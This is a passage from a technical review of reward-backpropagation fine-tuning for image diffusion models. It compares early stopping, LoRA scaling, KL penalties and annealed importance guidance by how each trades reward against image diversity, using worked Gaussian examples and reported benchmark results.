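ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which each train through one late step, got about 80% of the best method's gain in HPSv2.1. The rest seems to come mostly from scoring the finished image and covering more of the sampling run. When Wang and colleagues switched ReFL and DRTune to scoring the finished image, all five of their preference and quality scores improved, and HPSv2.1 rose from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune. FlowBP-Sparse, which uses no Jacobian between steps, did better than LeapAlign on the training reward. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, removing that Jacobian from LeapAlign lowered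 HPSv2.1 only from 0.409 to 0.406.

GenEval uses detectors to check objects, counts, colours and positions, so it should reward better layouts. Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts and found a clear advantage for early-step training on this benchmark. LeapAlign scored 0.742 and DRTune 0.710, against 0.654 for the base model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, DRaFT-LV beat both methods while training only the last step. Different training prompts may explain the conflict. Either way, a late-step gradient can improve composition, probably through the weights that all steps share.

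Both groups measured reward, image quality and agreement with the prompt, but not the variety of the images. Methods whose gradients reach the early sampling steps could in theory worsen collapse within a prompt, because those steps determine the layout, but these comparisons can't confirm or rule that out.

### Whether truncation is a regulariser

A regulariser should leave more variety, or less over-optimisation, at the same reward. The evidence doesn't show that truncation does either. Truncation raised the reward in Clark and colleagues' ablation, and the DRaFT-1 models still lost diversity. It is a regulariser only in the looser sense that it favours changes in style over changes in layout during a short run.

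The comparisons above don't match runs by reward, but scores from other reward models offer a partial test. In Wang and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1-dev, ReFL had a lower HPSv2.1 score than LeapAlign but a slightly higher PickScore, 23.69 against 23.62, which could mean that the shorter gradient overfits less. Reaching further back into the chain doesn't have to worsen over-optimisation, though, since FlowBP-Bridge trains many more steps and scored higher than ReFL on both, with a PickScore of 23.80.

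The 2026 experiments also contain restraints unrelated to truncation. Liang and colleagues minimise max(0, λ − r), the kind of reward ceiling that ReFL's formula may also contain. Once all of a generator's images score above λ, the loss is zero and training can stop with the variety of the images intact. The ceiling therefore changes the set of solutions, which truncation doesn't do. Wang and colleagues used the same threshold, λ = 0.55, for their own methods.

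At that setting the ceiling probably has little effect, because the average HPSv2.1 score reached only about 0.41. Liang and colleagues also tried λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.95, and they blame overly aggressive optimisation for the poorer results at 0.95. That explanation fits their formula only if some training images scored above 0.75, because the gradient below the threshold is the same for every λ. The difference between those two runs, 0.007 in HPSv2.1 and 0.10 in ImageReward, may therefore be mostly chance, and some of the gaps between competing methods are no larger.

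Weight averaging probably matters more. Both groups keep a running average of the weights with a decay of 0.995 per update, and Liang and colleagues left out ReFL's pre-training loss because they found averaging sufficient to prevent overfitting. If the average starts at the base model and isn't corrected for that start, the base weights still make up 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, of it after 300 updates. Averaging then pulls the model toward the base model, which the reward gradient doesn't do at any K.

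## Early stopping and LoRA scaling compared with a tilt

Stopping a run early and scaling down its LoRA weights both leave the generator partway between the base model and the fully trained one. Neither needs a reference distribution in the loss, and both take little extra compute. Clark and colleagues point out that a KL penalty requires a separate training run for each penalty strength, while a single run can provide any number of checkpoints, and its LoRA weights can be scaled by any value of s. They suggest that users could adjust s when generating images, much as they already adjust guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image.

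*EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes human motion generators with differentiable rewards, still relies on substitutes for a KL penalty. Its main loss has no KL term, but its implementation supports early stopping and LoRA. Adding a KL term lessened overfitting and improved diversity but slightly reduced quality, so the substitutes had not fully replaced a KL penalty.

### A case with an exact answer

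Take a base model whose "images" are single numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is r(x) = −(x − 3)²/2, which peaks at 3. The generator turns standard normal noise z into

x = a·z + b

and starts at a = 1 and b = 0, where it reproduces the base model. Its average reward is −(a² + (b − 3)²)/2, so the gradient is −a for the stretch a and 3 − b for the shift b. With small steps, gradient ascent gives

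a = e^(−t), b = 3(1 − e^(−t))

where t is the learning rate times the number of updates. As t grows, the generator approaches the point mass at 3. A run that stops at time t has covered a share s = 1 − e^(−t) of the way, and its samples follow

N(3s, (1 − s)²)

The tilted distribution is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − (x − 3)²/(2β)). Completing the square shows that it is also normal, with mean 3/(1 + β) and variance β/(1 + β). Setting s = 1/(1 + β) gives it the same mean as the stopped model:

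N(3s, 1 − s)

At s = 0.5 both distributions have their centre at 1.5, but the stopped model has a variance of 0.25 and the tilt 0.5. The stopped model also has the higher average reward, −1.25 against −1.375, simply because fewer of its samples are far from 3. A fairer comparison holds the reward fixed. The tilt with an average reward of −1.25 has β ≈ 0.90, a mean of 1.58 and a variance of 0.47. Here is the same comparison at three points in training, with KL divergences from the base model in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

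| s | Average reward | Variance, stopped | Variance, tilt | KL, stopped | KL, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.05 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.443 | 1.353 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.453 | 4.855 |

The two are nearly the same early in training and quite different near the end. The gap follows from the identity for J behind the tilted distribution. If a distribution p has the same average reward as a tilt p*, the identity becomes

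KL(p, p_base) = KL(p*, p_base) + KL(p, p*)

The last term is zero only when p = p*, so only the tilt achieves this reward at the lowest possible divergence. For the stopped model at s = 0.5, the last term is 1.443 − 1.353 = 0.090.

At the same divergence from the base model, 1.443 nats, the tilt has an average reward of −1.17, compared with −1.25 for the stopped model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit form of KL regularisation. It also reports a similar result for language models by Gao and colleagues, who found that an explicit penalty extracts more of the proxy reward at the same KL distance, but no more of the true reward. The Gaussian example reproduces the gain in proxy reward, but it has no separate true reward, so it can't test whether that would improve too. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that a higher score at the same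 divergence may not mean better images.

### Why scaling gives the same path here

The converged generator has a = 0 and b = 3. Scaling the weight change from the base model by s gives a = 1 − s and b = 3s, and early stopping gives the same result. This is because the average reward has the same curvature in a and b, so gradient ascent moves straight to the maximum, along the same line as scaling.

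Early stopping and LoRA scaling no longer agree if the generator is written as x = a·z + 2c, with c starting at 0. This generator can produce the same distributions as before and converges to the same point mass, but a change in c now moves the samples twice as far. The mean therefore approaches 3 faster, as 3(1 − e^(−4t)), and a has only fallen to 0.84 when the mean reaches 1.5. Stopping there leaves a variance of 0.71, more than the tilt's 0.5, while scaling the converged weights to give the same mean still leaves 0.25.

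Early stopping gives the tilt exactly when the generator is written as x = a·z + √2·c. The stopped model is then N(3s, 1 − s), where s = 1 − e^(−2t). A small change δ in the mean produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2a²), and the same change in a produces twice that. The √2 matches this ratio by making gradient ascent move the mean twice as far as a per unit of gradient. The tilt is the same in all three versions because it depends only on the base distribution and the reward, but where a stopped run ends up relative to it depends on how the generator is written.

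In a real network, the paths of early stopping and LoRA scaling separate for additional reasons. The reward curves much more in some weight directions than in others, and this curvature changes as the weights move, so training follows a curved path while scaling follows a straight line. Scaling the LoRA update by half may therefore give weights far from any that training passed through. Training also updates the LoRA matrices A and B separately, while scaling multiplies their product by a constant.

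The optimiser also matters, because Adam tends to even out step sizes across weights. In the extreme case, an optimiser that always moved a and b by equal amounts would bring a to 0 when b had only reached 1. The generator would then be a point mass at a mean where the tilt still has a variance of 0.67.

### Moving samples and reweighting them

Reward backpropagation moves samples toward higher reward, while a tilt changes only how often each possible output occurs. In the two-peak example, backpropagation kept the even split between the peaks, and the tilt changed it.

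Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out this contrast for image generators in *WTF?!*, noting that moving samples, unlike a tilt, can change the base model's proportions among outputs with equal reward. In the Gaussian example, x = 2 and x = 4 both have a reward of −0.5. The base model and every tilt of it produce values near 2 about 400 times as often as values near 4. In the stopped model at s = 0.5, the ratio is about 160,000.

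The stopped model is also an optimum, but for a different penalty. Mammadov and colleagues show that when the penalty is the cost of transporting samples, the best destination for each sample can be found separately. Suppose the cost is β/2 times the squared distance. A base sample x then goes to the y that maximises

r(y) − (β/2) · (y − x)²

which is y = (1 − s)·x + 3s, with s = 1/(1 + β). The transported samples follow N(3s, (1 − s)²), the same distribution as the stopped model.

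By this measure the stopped model is closer to the base model than the tilt is. At an average reward of −1.25, its samples have moved a mean squared distance of 2.50, whereas turning the base model into the tilt takes at least 2.58. (Mammadov and colleagues use a different cost in their own method. It measures how much one has to steer a sample away from the path that the pre-trained generator would have given it.)

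Robust optimisation uses both notions of distance to find decisions that still work well when the assumed distribution is wrong. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes errors in the likelihood of outcomes from errors in the outcomes themselves, and gives a framework that allows for both.

Reweighting can be a gradual process too. Mathematicians describe the two kinds of change as gradient flows in different geometries. In Wasserstein geometry, probability has to travel from one place to another. In Fisher–Rao geometry, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains, it disappears in one place and appears in another. *Multi-Objective Optimization via Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow* (2023) describes the second kind of flow as reshaping the density at each point according to how far some quantity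 there lies from its average. If that quantity is the reward, the flow is

∂p/∂τ = p · (r − E_p[r])

and its solution, starting from the base model, is proportional to p_base · exp(τ·r). This is the tilt with β = 1/τ. So early stopping does give an exact tilt when the process being stopped is a reweighting. Reward backpropagation isn't one, because the slope at a sample carries no information about how that sample's reward compares with the average.

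*Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that reweighting preserves a distribution's support (the set of outputs it can produce), while transport can expand it. A scaled generator could therefore produce outputs that neither the base model nor the fully trained model produces. In the two-peak example, if outputs changed in proportion to the weights, a sample that full training moves from −1 to +1 would be at 0 when s = 0.5, and the base model produces almost nothing near 0. Clark and colleagues found that scaling smoothly changed the content and style of generated images, so image generators seem to behave better than this example suggests.

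Methods that move samples can still reach a tilt if the objective names it. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, take the tilted distribution as the target and move samples so as to reduce a divergence from it. With the KL divergence, the velocity of a sample at x is

∇r(x)/β + ∇log p_base(x) − ∇log p(x)

The first term pushes samples towards higher reward, as reward backpropagation does. The second pulls them towards outputs that the base model produces often, and the third pushes them away from regions where samples are already concentrated. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, the variance stops falling at 0.5.

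The convergence theorem that Hwang and colleagues cite requires a strongly log-concave target, which rules out multiple peaks, and they acknowledge that practical targets generally don't meet this requirement. During training they replace the base distribution with the current generator's, because a fixed one made optimisation less stable. If every round reached its target, the tilts would multiply and the effective β would shrink each round.

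### The lemma on LoRA scaling

Jena and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for LoRA scaling. Their second lemma says that the scaled weights minimise the original loss plus a quadratic penalty on distance from the base weights. Let f(θ) be the loss, which is minus the average reward, and let θ* = θ_base + Δ be the weights at the end of training, where Δ is LoRA's contribution. The proof goes as follows:

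1. Assume that θ* minimises f and that f is convex around it. The gradient at θ* is then zero, so nearby f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. (The usual factor of ½ is missing, but this doesn't affect the result.)
2. Add the penalty α · (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base), with α ≥ 0.
3. Set the gradient of the sum to zero, which gives H(θ − θ*) + α·H(θ − θ_base) = 0.
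4. Solve for θ to get θ = θ_base + Δ/(1 + α).

Scaling by s = 1/(1 + α) therefore solves the penalised problem, and s = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.

The approximate loss and the penalty are quadratics with the same curvature, one minimised at θ* and the other at θ_base, so their weighted sum is minimised on the straight line between them. The curvatures match only because the proof builds the penalty from the loss's own Hessian. The lemma's term for this penalty is Tikhonov or L2 regularisation, but the proof's term, Mahalanobis distance, is more accurate because the penalty weights some directions more than others. Plain L2 regularisation would add α·‖θ − θ_base‖². Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, it would keep a share h/(h + α) of the trained change. Because that share varies with h, the solution would generally leave the line.

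This weighting is a serious limitation, because H measures how much the reward responds to a change in the weights, not how much the images do. Suppose some change in the weights turns every astronaut to face left, and the scorer gives the same score whichever way they face. H is zero along that direction in weight space, so the penalty is zero too, whereas a KL penalty would penalise the lost variety. The scaled weights are also only one of many minimisers when such directions exist.

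The proof's assumptions are also demanding. A quadratic approximation around θ* is good for s near 1, but scaling is useful because it can go much further back toward the base model. Training must also have reached a true minimum. If it stops while the reward is still rising, the gradient at θ* isn't zero and the third step of the proof fails. There may be no minimum at finite weights. For example, if the Gaussian generator used e^w as its stretch, reaching the point mass would require w = −∞. LoRA also searches only among low-rank changes, so θ* can be the best of those without being a minimum of f over all the weights.

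The Gaussian example, as first written, meets all of these conditions. Its loss is exactly quadratic with a minimum at finite weights, and its curvature is the same in both directions, so the penalty is plain L2. The lemma therefore holds exactly, but the scaled model still differs from the tilt. Jena and colleagues don't claim the two should match, since they describe scaling as regularising the weights and the KL penalty as regularising the outputs. Their lemma supports interpreting s as the strength of some regularisation, but it doesn't show how to convert s into β.

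### Early stopping as a penalty on weights

Early stopping has an older and more exact theory. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. They analyze gradient descent that starts from zero and takes infinitesimal steps. By time t, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−th) of the distance to the solution along a direction with curvature h. Ridge regression, which adds the plain L2 penalty λ‖θ‖², covers a fraction h/(h + λ) of the same distance.

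The two behave similarly when λ = 1/t. Ali and colleagues prove that the stopped model's risk, its expected squared error, is then never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. But no choice of λ for a given t makes the two agree in every direction. Stopping solves its own penalised problem exactly, and the weight of the penalty along a direction with curvature h is

h / (e^(th) − 1)

This penalty is about 1/t where the loss is nearly flat and close to zero where it is steep. Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the same formula would penalise distance from the base weights.

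It is now possible to compare stopping with scaling. In the table, each method goes half of the way along a direction with curvature 1:

| Method | Share of the way | Share at h = 1 | Share at h = 4 | Penalty at h = 1 | Penalty at h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA scaling, s = 0.5 | s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain L2, λ = 1 | h/(h + λ) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Early stopping, t = log 2 | 1 − e^(−th) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.27 |

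Early stopping and LoRA scaling both limit how far the weights move. Early stopping nearly completes the changes along high-curvature directions and barely starts those along low-curvature ones, so it amounts to a penalty that shrinks as curvature grows. Scaling the LoRA update by one half keeps half of the change in every direction, which amounts to a penalty that grows with curvature.

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend the equivalence to steps of finite size and any learning-rate schedule, with a penalty that again varies by direction. Conversely, reaching a given ridge solution by early stopping requires a separate learning rate for each direction. They also mention that a neural network can sometimes train much like a linear model. This probably no longer holds for a fine-tuning run that changes the generator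 enough to collapse it.

The classical reason for stopping early doesn't carry over very well either. In regression, as Sonthalia and colleagues explain, the error from not yet having learned the signal falls during training while the error from fitting noise rises, and a good stopping time balances the two. Errors in a reward model might behave like noise and do most of their damage late, but the loss of variety need not come late, because it is part of what the objective rewards. In the Gaussian example, the spread shrinks from the first update, at exactly the same relative rate as the distance between the mean and 3, so there is no stopping time at which the samples have improved and the spread hasn't shrunk.

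### Distance in weights and distance in distribution

Clark and colleagues also combine fine-tuned models by adding their LoRA weights, which produced images that mix the styles of PickScore and HPSv2. In the Gaussian example, adding weight changes doesn't give the tilt for the combined rewards, which is N(0, 1/3) at β = 1. If one generator is trained on the reward above and another on its mirror image, which peaks at −3, both end with a = 0. Adding the two full changes to the base weights gives a = −1 and b = 0. These weights are far from the base weights, a = 1 and b = 0, but they produce exactly the base distribution because −z has the same distribution as z. Adding half of each change gives a = 0 and b = 0, which is a point mass at 0.

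A tiny change in the weights can also change the distribution a lot. For nearby distributions the KL divergence is approximately quadratic, and *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport* identifies its Hessian as the Fisher–Rao metric, which depends on the generator's current parameters. Shifting the mean by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of 0.00005 nats when a = 1, but 0.5 nats when a = 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. A penalty on weights with fixed coefficients is the same in both cases, so it is far too weak just before a collapse.

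The stopping time t and the scale s also don't correspond to a single β across prompts. Suppose a generator has a separate stretch and shift for each of two prompts, with reward −(x − 3)²/2 for the first and the steeper reward −2(x − 3)² for the second. The curvatures are 1 and 4, so the shares in the table apply. The tilt at β = 1 moves the mean half of the way to 3 on the first prompt and 80% of the way on the second. Scaling by s = 0.5 moves it half of the way on both, which matches a tilt with β = 1 on the first prompt and β = 4 on the second. For stopping at t = log 2, the matching values are 1 and 0.27. Compared with a tilt that uses the same β for both prompts, scaling therefore moves the mean too little on the steeper reward, while stopping moves it too far. These values of β match only the means, since the stopped and scaled models are narrower than the corresponding tilts.

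The effect of a given s also depends on how long training ran. In the original example, scaling by 0.5 gives N(1.5, 0.25) if training has converged, but N(0.75, 0.56) if it stopped halfway. In a real model, prompts also share weights, so progress on one prompt depends on which others are in the training set and how steep their rewards are. A user could partly compensate by choosing s separately for each prompt, since scaling happens when the images are generated. This would adjust how far that prompt's images move from the base model, but wouldn't restore the base model's proportions among equally good images.

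## Measured trade-offs between reward and diversity

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty as ways to limit reward exploitation. They trained DRaFT-LV on one preference model, HPSv2, for 10,000 updates, then scored the images with another, PickScore. Real improvements should raise both scores, while exploiting a flaw found only in HPSv2 should raise only the HPSv2 score. A good method therefore keeps PickScore high at a given HPSv2 score.

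They varied the scaling factor s, the checkpoint, and the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty was the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and base models at the last denoising step. Scaling worked best, but the paper shows this only in a graph and doesn't state the size of the advantage. Because the penalty covered just one of 50 steps, the result doesn't show how scaling compares with a penalty on all of them.

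The same group used scaling for their uncurated samples from the large model trained jointly on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. They set s = 0.75 after training to reduce overfitting, but didn't measure how much diversity this restored.

### What a second reward model can show

In the other direction, Clark and colleagues report that training DRaFT-LV on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2870, about 21% of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Changing the training prompts reduced the gain much less. With HPSv2 as the reward and training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the score was 0.3349, or 78% of the gain.

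The other 79% of the gain is therefore specific to the reward model. It isn't necessarily over-optimisation, because two sound measures of image quality can rank images differently. For example, HPSv2 scores colourful pictures higher, and some users want them.

The test can also be too lenient. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the OpenCLIP-H network. If they share a flaw, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like an improvement.

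A second scorer also cannot detect collapse within a prompt, because it scores each image in isolation. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* notes that PickScore and ImageReward score images this way.

### Recall, FID and spectral distance

To measure diversity, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. They passed the images through Inception, an image classifier, and compared the resulting 2,048-number feature vectors with those of the base model's images.

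Recall measures how much of the base model's range a fine-tuned model still covers. Each image from the fine-tuned model is the centre of a sphere in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the model's other images. Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. If the fine-tuned model's images are close together, the spheres are small and recall is low.

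FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + tr( Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^(1/2) )

It therefore increases when fine-tuning changes the style of every image, even if the images remain as varied as before. Jena and colleagues introduced the spectral distance to avoid this. It compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which give the amount of spread along each principal direction:

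SCD = Σ_i (λ_i − λ′_i)²

A second version uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that proportional changes count equally in wide and narrow directions.

FID and the spectral distance can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose there is a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base model. One fine-tuned model moves the mean to 2 without changing the standard deviation, while another shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 without changing the mean. FID is 4 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so the second scores better even though it has lost most of its variety. The spectral distance is 0 for the first and about 0.92 for the second.

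The spectral distance ignores which features vary, so a model could lose all variety in pose, gain as much in background texture, and still have a distance of zero.

Pooling images from different prompts can also hide a collapse. The variance of pooled features is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance between the prompts' means. A generator that made one fixed image for each of the 40 prompts would lose only the within-prompt variance.

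Diversity measures also give conflicting results on newer models. *RefMix* (2026) adds a diversity-preserving step to reinforcement learning methods. For one of those methods on PickScore, the step raised three diversity scores but slightly lowered a fourth that takes reward into account.

### The same KL weight on two models

Jena and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, with PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. They tried KL weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so testing all eight weights on every combination of model and reward would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

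No single weight suited both models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at a weight of 0.1 and broke down at 10. Stable Diffusion XL made high-quality images at 10 but showed no visible improvement at small weights.

The breakdown can't come from the exact KL-penalised optimum, which approaches p_base as the KL weight grows. More likely causes are unstable training or the approximate penalty, whose gradient passed only through the last step. Latent size doesn't obviously explain it. XL latents hold four times as many numbers, so a summed squared error should weigh more heavily on XL, the model that didn't break down.

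Jena and colleagues plotted reward against each measure of variety. They measured reward on more than 1,600 PartiPrompts prompts and 3,200 HPSv2 benchmark prompts, but variety on the 40 chosen prompts. Each point therefore combines reward and variety from different prompts.

On the models trained on PickScore, LoRA scaling generally gave a better trade-off than the KL penalty. Its FID was competitive even with the proposed method, but its recall was low and its spectral distance was higher, especially on XL. These results are consistent with scaled models staying near the base model on average but producing too narrow a distribution, as in the Gaussian example.

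On the models trained on HPSv2, the order reversed and the KL penalty seemed to do better than scaling. Clark and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 and found scaling best, but they measured transfer to PickScore, while Jena's group measured variety relative to the base model. Both results may be right, since scaling could preserve PickScore better while the KL penalty preserves more variety. Together, they rule out the claim that scaling is the better substitute in general.

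*Distribution-Based Regularization* reports a more recent sweep that compares models at equal reward, which avoids one weakness of such curves. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a reinforcement learning method called RAM, using three random seeds per setting, and measured each run at the first checkpoint that reached a score of 0.95. KL weights of 1, 2 and 3 gave DreamSim diversities of 0.163, 0.170 and 0.184, compared with 0.302 for the base model. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 recovered only about 15% of the diversity lost at a weight of 1. At a weight of 4, not all three runs reached 0.95.

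### Annealed importance guidance

A KL penalty and LoRA scaling both restrain every sampling step. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps need the restraint most, because those steps decide which kind of image a sample becomes. Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), requires no further training. It generates an image as follows:

1. Start from noise x_T and run both the base model and the DRaFT model on it.
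2. Average their outputs, with weight γ on the base model and 1 − γ on the DRaFT model.
3. Take an ordinary sampling step with the averaged output.
4. Lower γ and repeat, so that γ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

The schedule is

γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

With p = 1, the base model's weight falls linearly. With p = 2, which Jena and colleagues used for their example images, the base model has more than half the weight for the first 71% of the run. With p = 5, the highest value they tried, it keeps more than half for the first 87%. A user can change p for each image, much like s, but running two networks roughly doubles the compute needed for sampling.

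The argument for AIG is that noise merges different kinds of image. If two clean images are a distance m apart, the centres of their noised versions are √α_t · m apart. At α_t = 0.01 that is a tenth of the original distance, and the noise hides most of the difference. Jena and colleagues therefore use the base model for the early steps and the DRaFT model near the end, when it can improve the style without changing the layout much.

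AIG is named after annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of intermediate distributions. In AIG, these are proportional to p_base^γ · p_θ^(1−γ) at each noise level, where p_θ is the DRaFT model's distribution. The last, at γ = 0, is p_θ itself. If the sampler mixed fully at each level, AIG would reproduce the DRaFT model's collapse. It keeps diversity because late steps can't move a sample far, so there is no reason to expect its output to match a tilt with any particular β.

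AIG gave the best trade-off on the PickScore models, for both versions of Stable Diffusion. Its lead was smaller on the HPSv2 models.

AIG is the sampler that the 36 voters compared with DRaFT in Jena and colleagues' user study. Besides diversity, they judged image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of votes for AIG, for a tie and for DRaFT:

| Model and reward | More diverse | Better quality | Better match to prompt |
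|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, HPSv2 | 77 / 21 / 3 | 49 / 35 / 16 | 21 / 65 / 14 |
| SD 1.4, PickScore | 77 / 16 / 7 | 32 / 45 / 23 | 23 / 60 / 17 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 80 / 13 / 7 | 57 / 19 / 24 | 18 / 63 / 19 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 87 / 10 / 3 | 58 / 24 / 18 | 35 / 55 / 10 |

AIG has a clear advantage in diversity without a loss of quality. Most votes on prompt matching were ties. Giving every participant equal weight changed the results little. But participants never saw images from LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, so the evidence that AIG beats those methods comes only from the automatic measures.

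The ties are consistent with a limitation that Jena and colleagues acknowledge. AIG relies on every kind of image the base model makes having a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true of style, since almost any layout can have better light or colour, but it often fails for object counts and spatial relationships. If the early steps have laid out two apples and the prompt specifies three, the DRaFT model takes over too late to add the third.

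In 2025, Sorokin and colleagues tested switching from the base model to a ReFL model at a single step during sampling. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward and tried nine switching points in a 40-step run. More steps with the ReFL model generally gave better images but less variety. Using the base model for the first 10 steps made the images noticeably more diverse with no visible loss of quality.

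Ordinary ReFL needed about 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, which limits how much of the base model's variety a switch can keep. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that ReFL learns to make its changes early because the fine-tuned model runs every step during training. Their own method starts from noised photographs, so it has to work within the late steps. It reached similar or better quality with 10 steps.

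### Stopping and merging in later experiments

Early stopping did poorly in a 2025 test of DRaFT. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts. They took DRaFT's results from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation and averaged three random seeds. The table also includes DAS, which leaves the weights alone and searches for high-reward images during sampling:

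| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT, stopped | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

The stopped model had lost 29% of its diversity, and its ImageReward score had fallen sharply, although that score varied a lot between seeds. DAS reached the same aesthetic score without losing diversity. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of search as a way to draw approximate samples from a reward-tilted distribution, so the result suggests that an aesthetic score of 7.22 doesn't require the loss of variety seen in the stopped model. However, the diversity score pools all the animals, so it doesn't measure how much variety remained for each one.

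The timing of the loss matters for early stopping, and *MEND* (2026) gives figures for it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. MEND is a reinforcement learning method, so the timing may differ under reward backpropagation. With PickScore as the training reward, the results were:

| Updates | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
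| 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.252 |
| 150 | 23.65 | 3.31 | 0.99 | 0.240 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.238 |

Stopping at update 50 instead of 200 would have kept 80% of the gain in PickScore but avoided only 10% of the loss of diversity. HPSv3 and ImageReward scores also kept rising, so the longest run would have scored best in a test of transfer to other reward models, even though its images were the least varied.

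Scores from other evaluators did show a warning sign in MEND's run on the LAION aesthetic predictor: they all collapsed while the aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7. When MEND trained on HPSv2.1, even the score from the closely related HPSv3 fell between updates 100 and 200.

Some of the lost diversity may be recoverable. *ReNFT* (2026), which also studies reinforcement learning, replaced the last 50 updates of a PickScore training run with a repair procedure. The repaired model kept 98.9% of the PickScore that ordinary training reached. Across this test and a similar one on GenEval, the repair increased diversity by 55% to 59%, though the base model remained more diverse.

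For reward backpropagation on newer, faster generators, the evidence favours an explicit penalty over LoRA alone. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (Jacq, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) applied DRaFT to ImageNet models that generate an image in two or eight steps. Adding a squared penalty on changes to the model's predictions gave much better images than relying on LoRA. The evaluation allowed for early stopping, since the researchers tested models every 2,500 updates and kept only the best combinations of reward and FID. Their method did better than DRaFT in every setting.

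Merging is similar to scaling, because averaging two sets of LoRA weights halves each one. In *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), a LoRA trained for PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised that score from 21.78 to 23.36. At 80% strength, with 20% of a GenEval LoRA added, the merged model kept about 83% of the gain, and at 60% strength it kept about 60%. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in weight, but these results cover only reward, not variety.

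Mixing models' predictions during sampling can work far better than mixing their weights. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) combined Stable Diffusion 1.5 models trained for two conflicting rewards, JPEG compressibility and an aesthetic score. When both rewards counted equally, mixing predictions gave a combined reward of 0.59, while mixing weights gave 0.16. AIG also mixes predictions, which may partly explain its advantage over LoRA scaling.

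Merging is still used despite this. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) averages the LoRA weights of two runs, one trained with extra rewards to discourage reward hacking and one trained without them.

### Distance from the base model

Almost all of these experiments measure either the variety of a model's images or their distance from a fixed set, usually the base model's images. None measures distance from the tilted distribution. Jena and colleagues mark an ideal point on their graphs that combines the DRaFT model's reward with a perfect match to the base model. No model can reach that point, because a model that matched the base distribution exactly would also have the base model's average reward.

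Even the exact tilt would score lower on these measures. Suppose a tenth of the base model's images for a prompt are dull snapshots, and the tilt divides their odds against the other images by 100. Their share falls to about 0.1%, and a set of 50 images from the tilt has about a 95% chance of containing none. Recall could then drop to around 0.9, even though the model matches the tilt exactly. A model that kept all the snapshots would have higher recall but be further from the tilt.

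The spectral distance can produce the opposite error. A model that made only strange textures, with the same spread as the base model's images, would score zero, the best possible value, even though the tilted distribution at any ordinary β would give those textures almost no probability.

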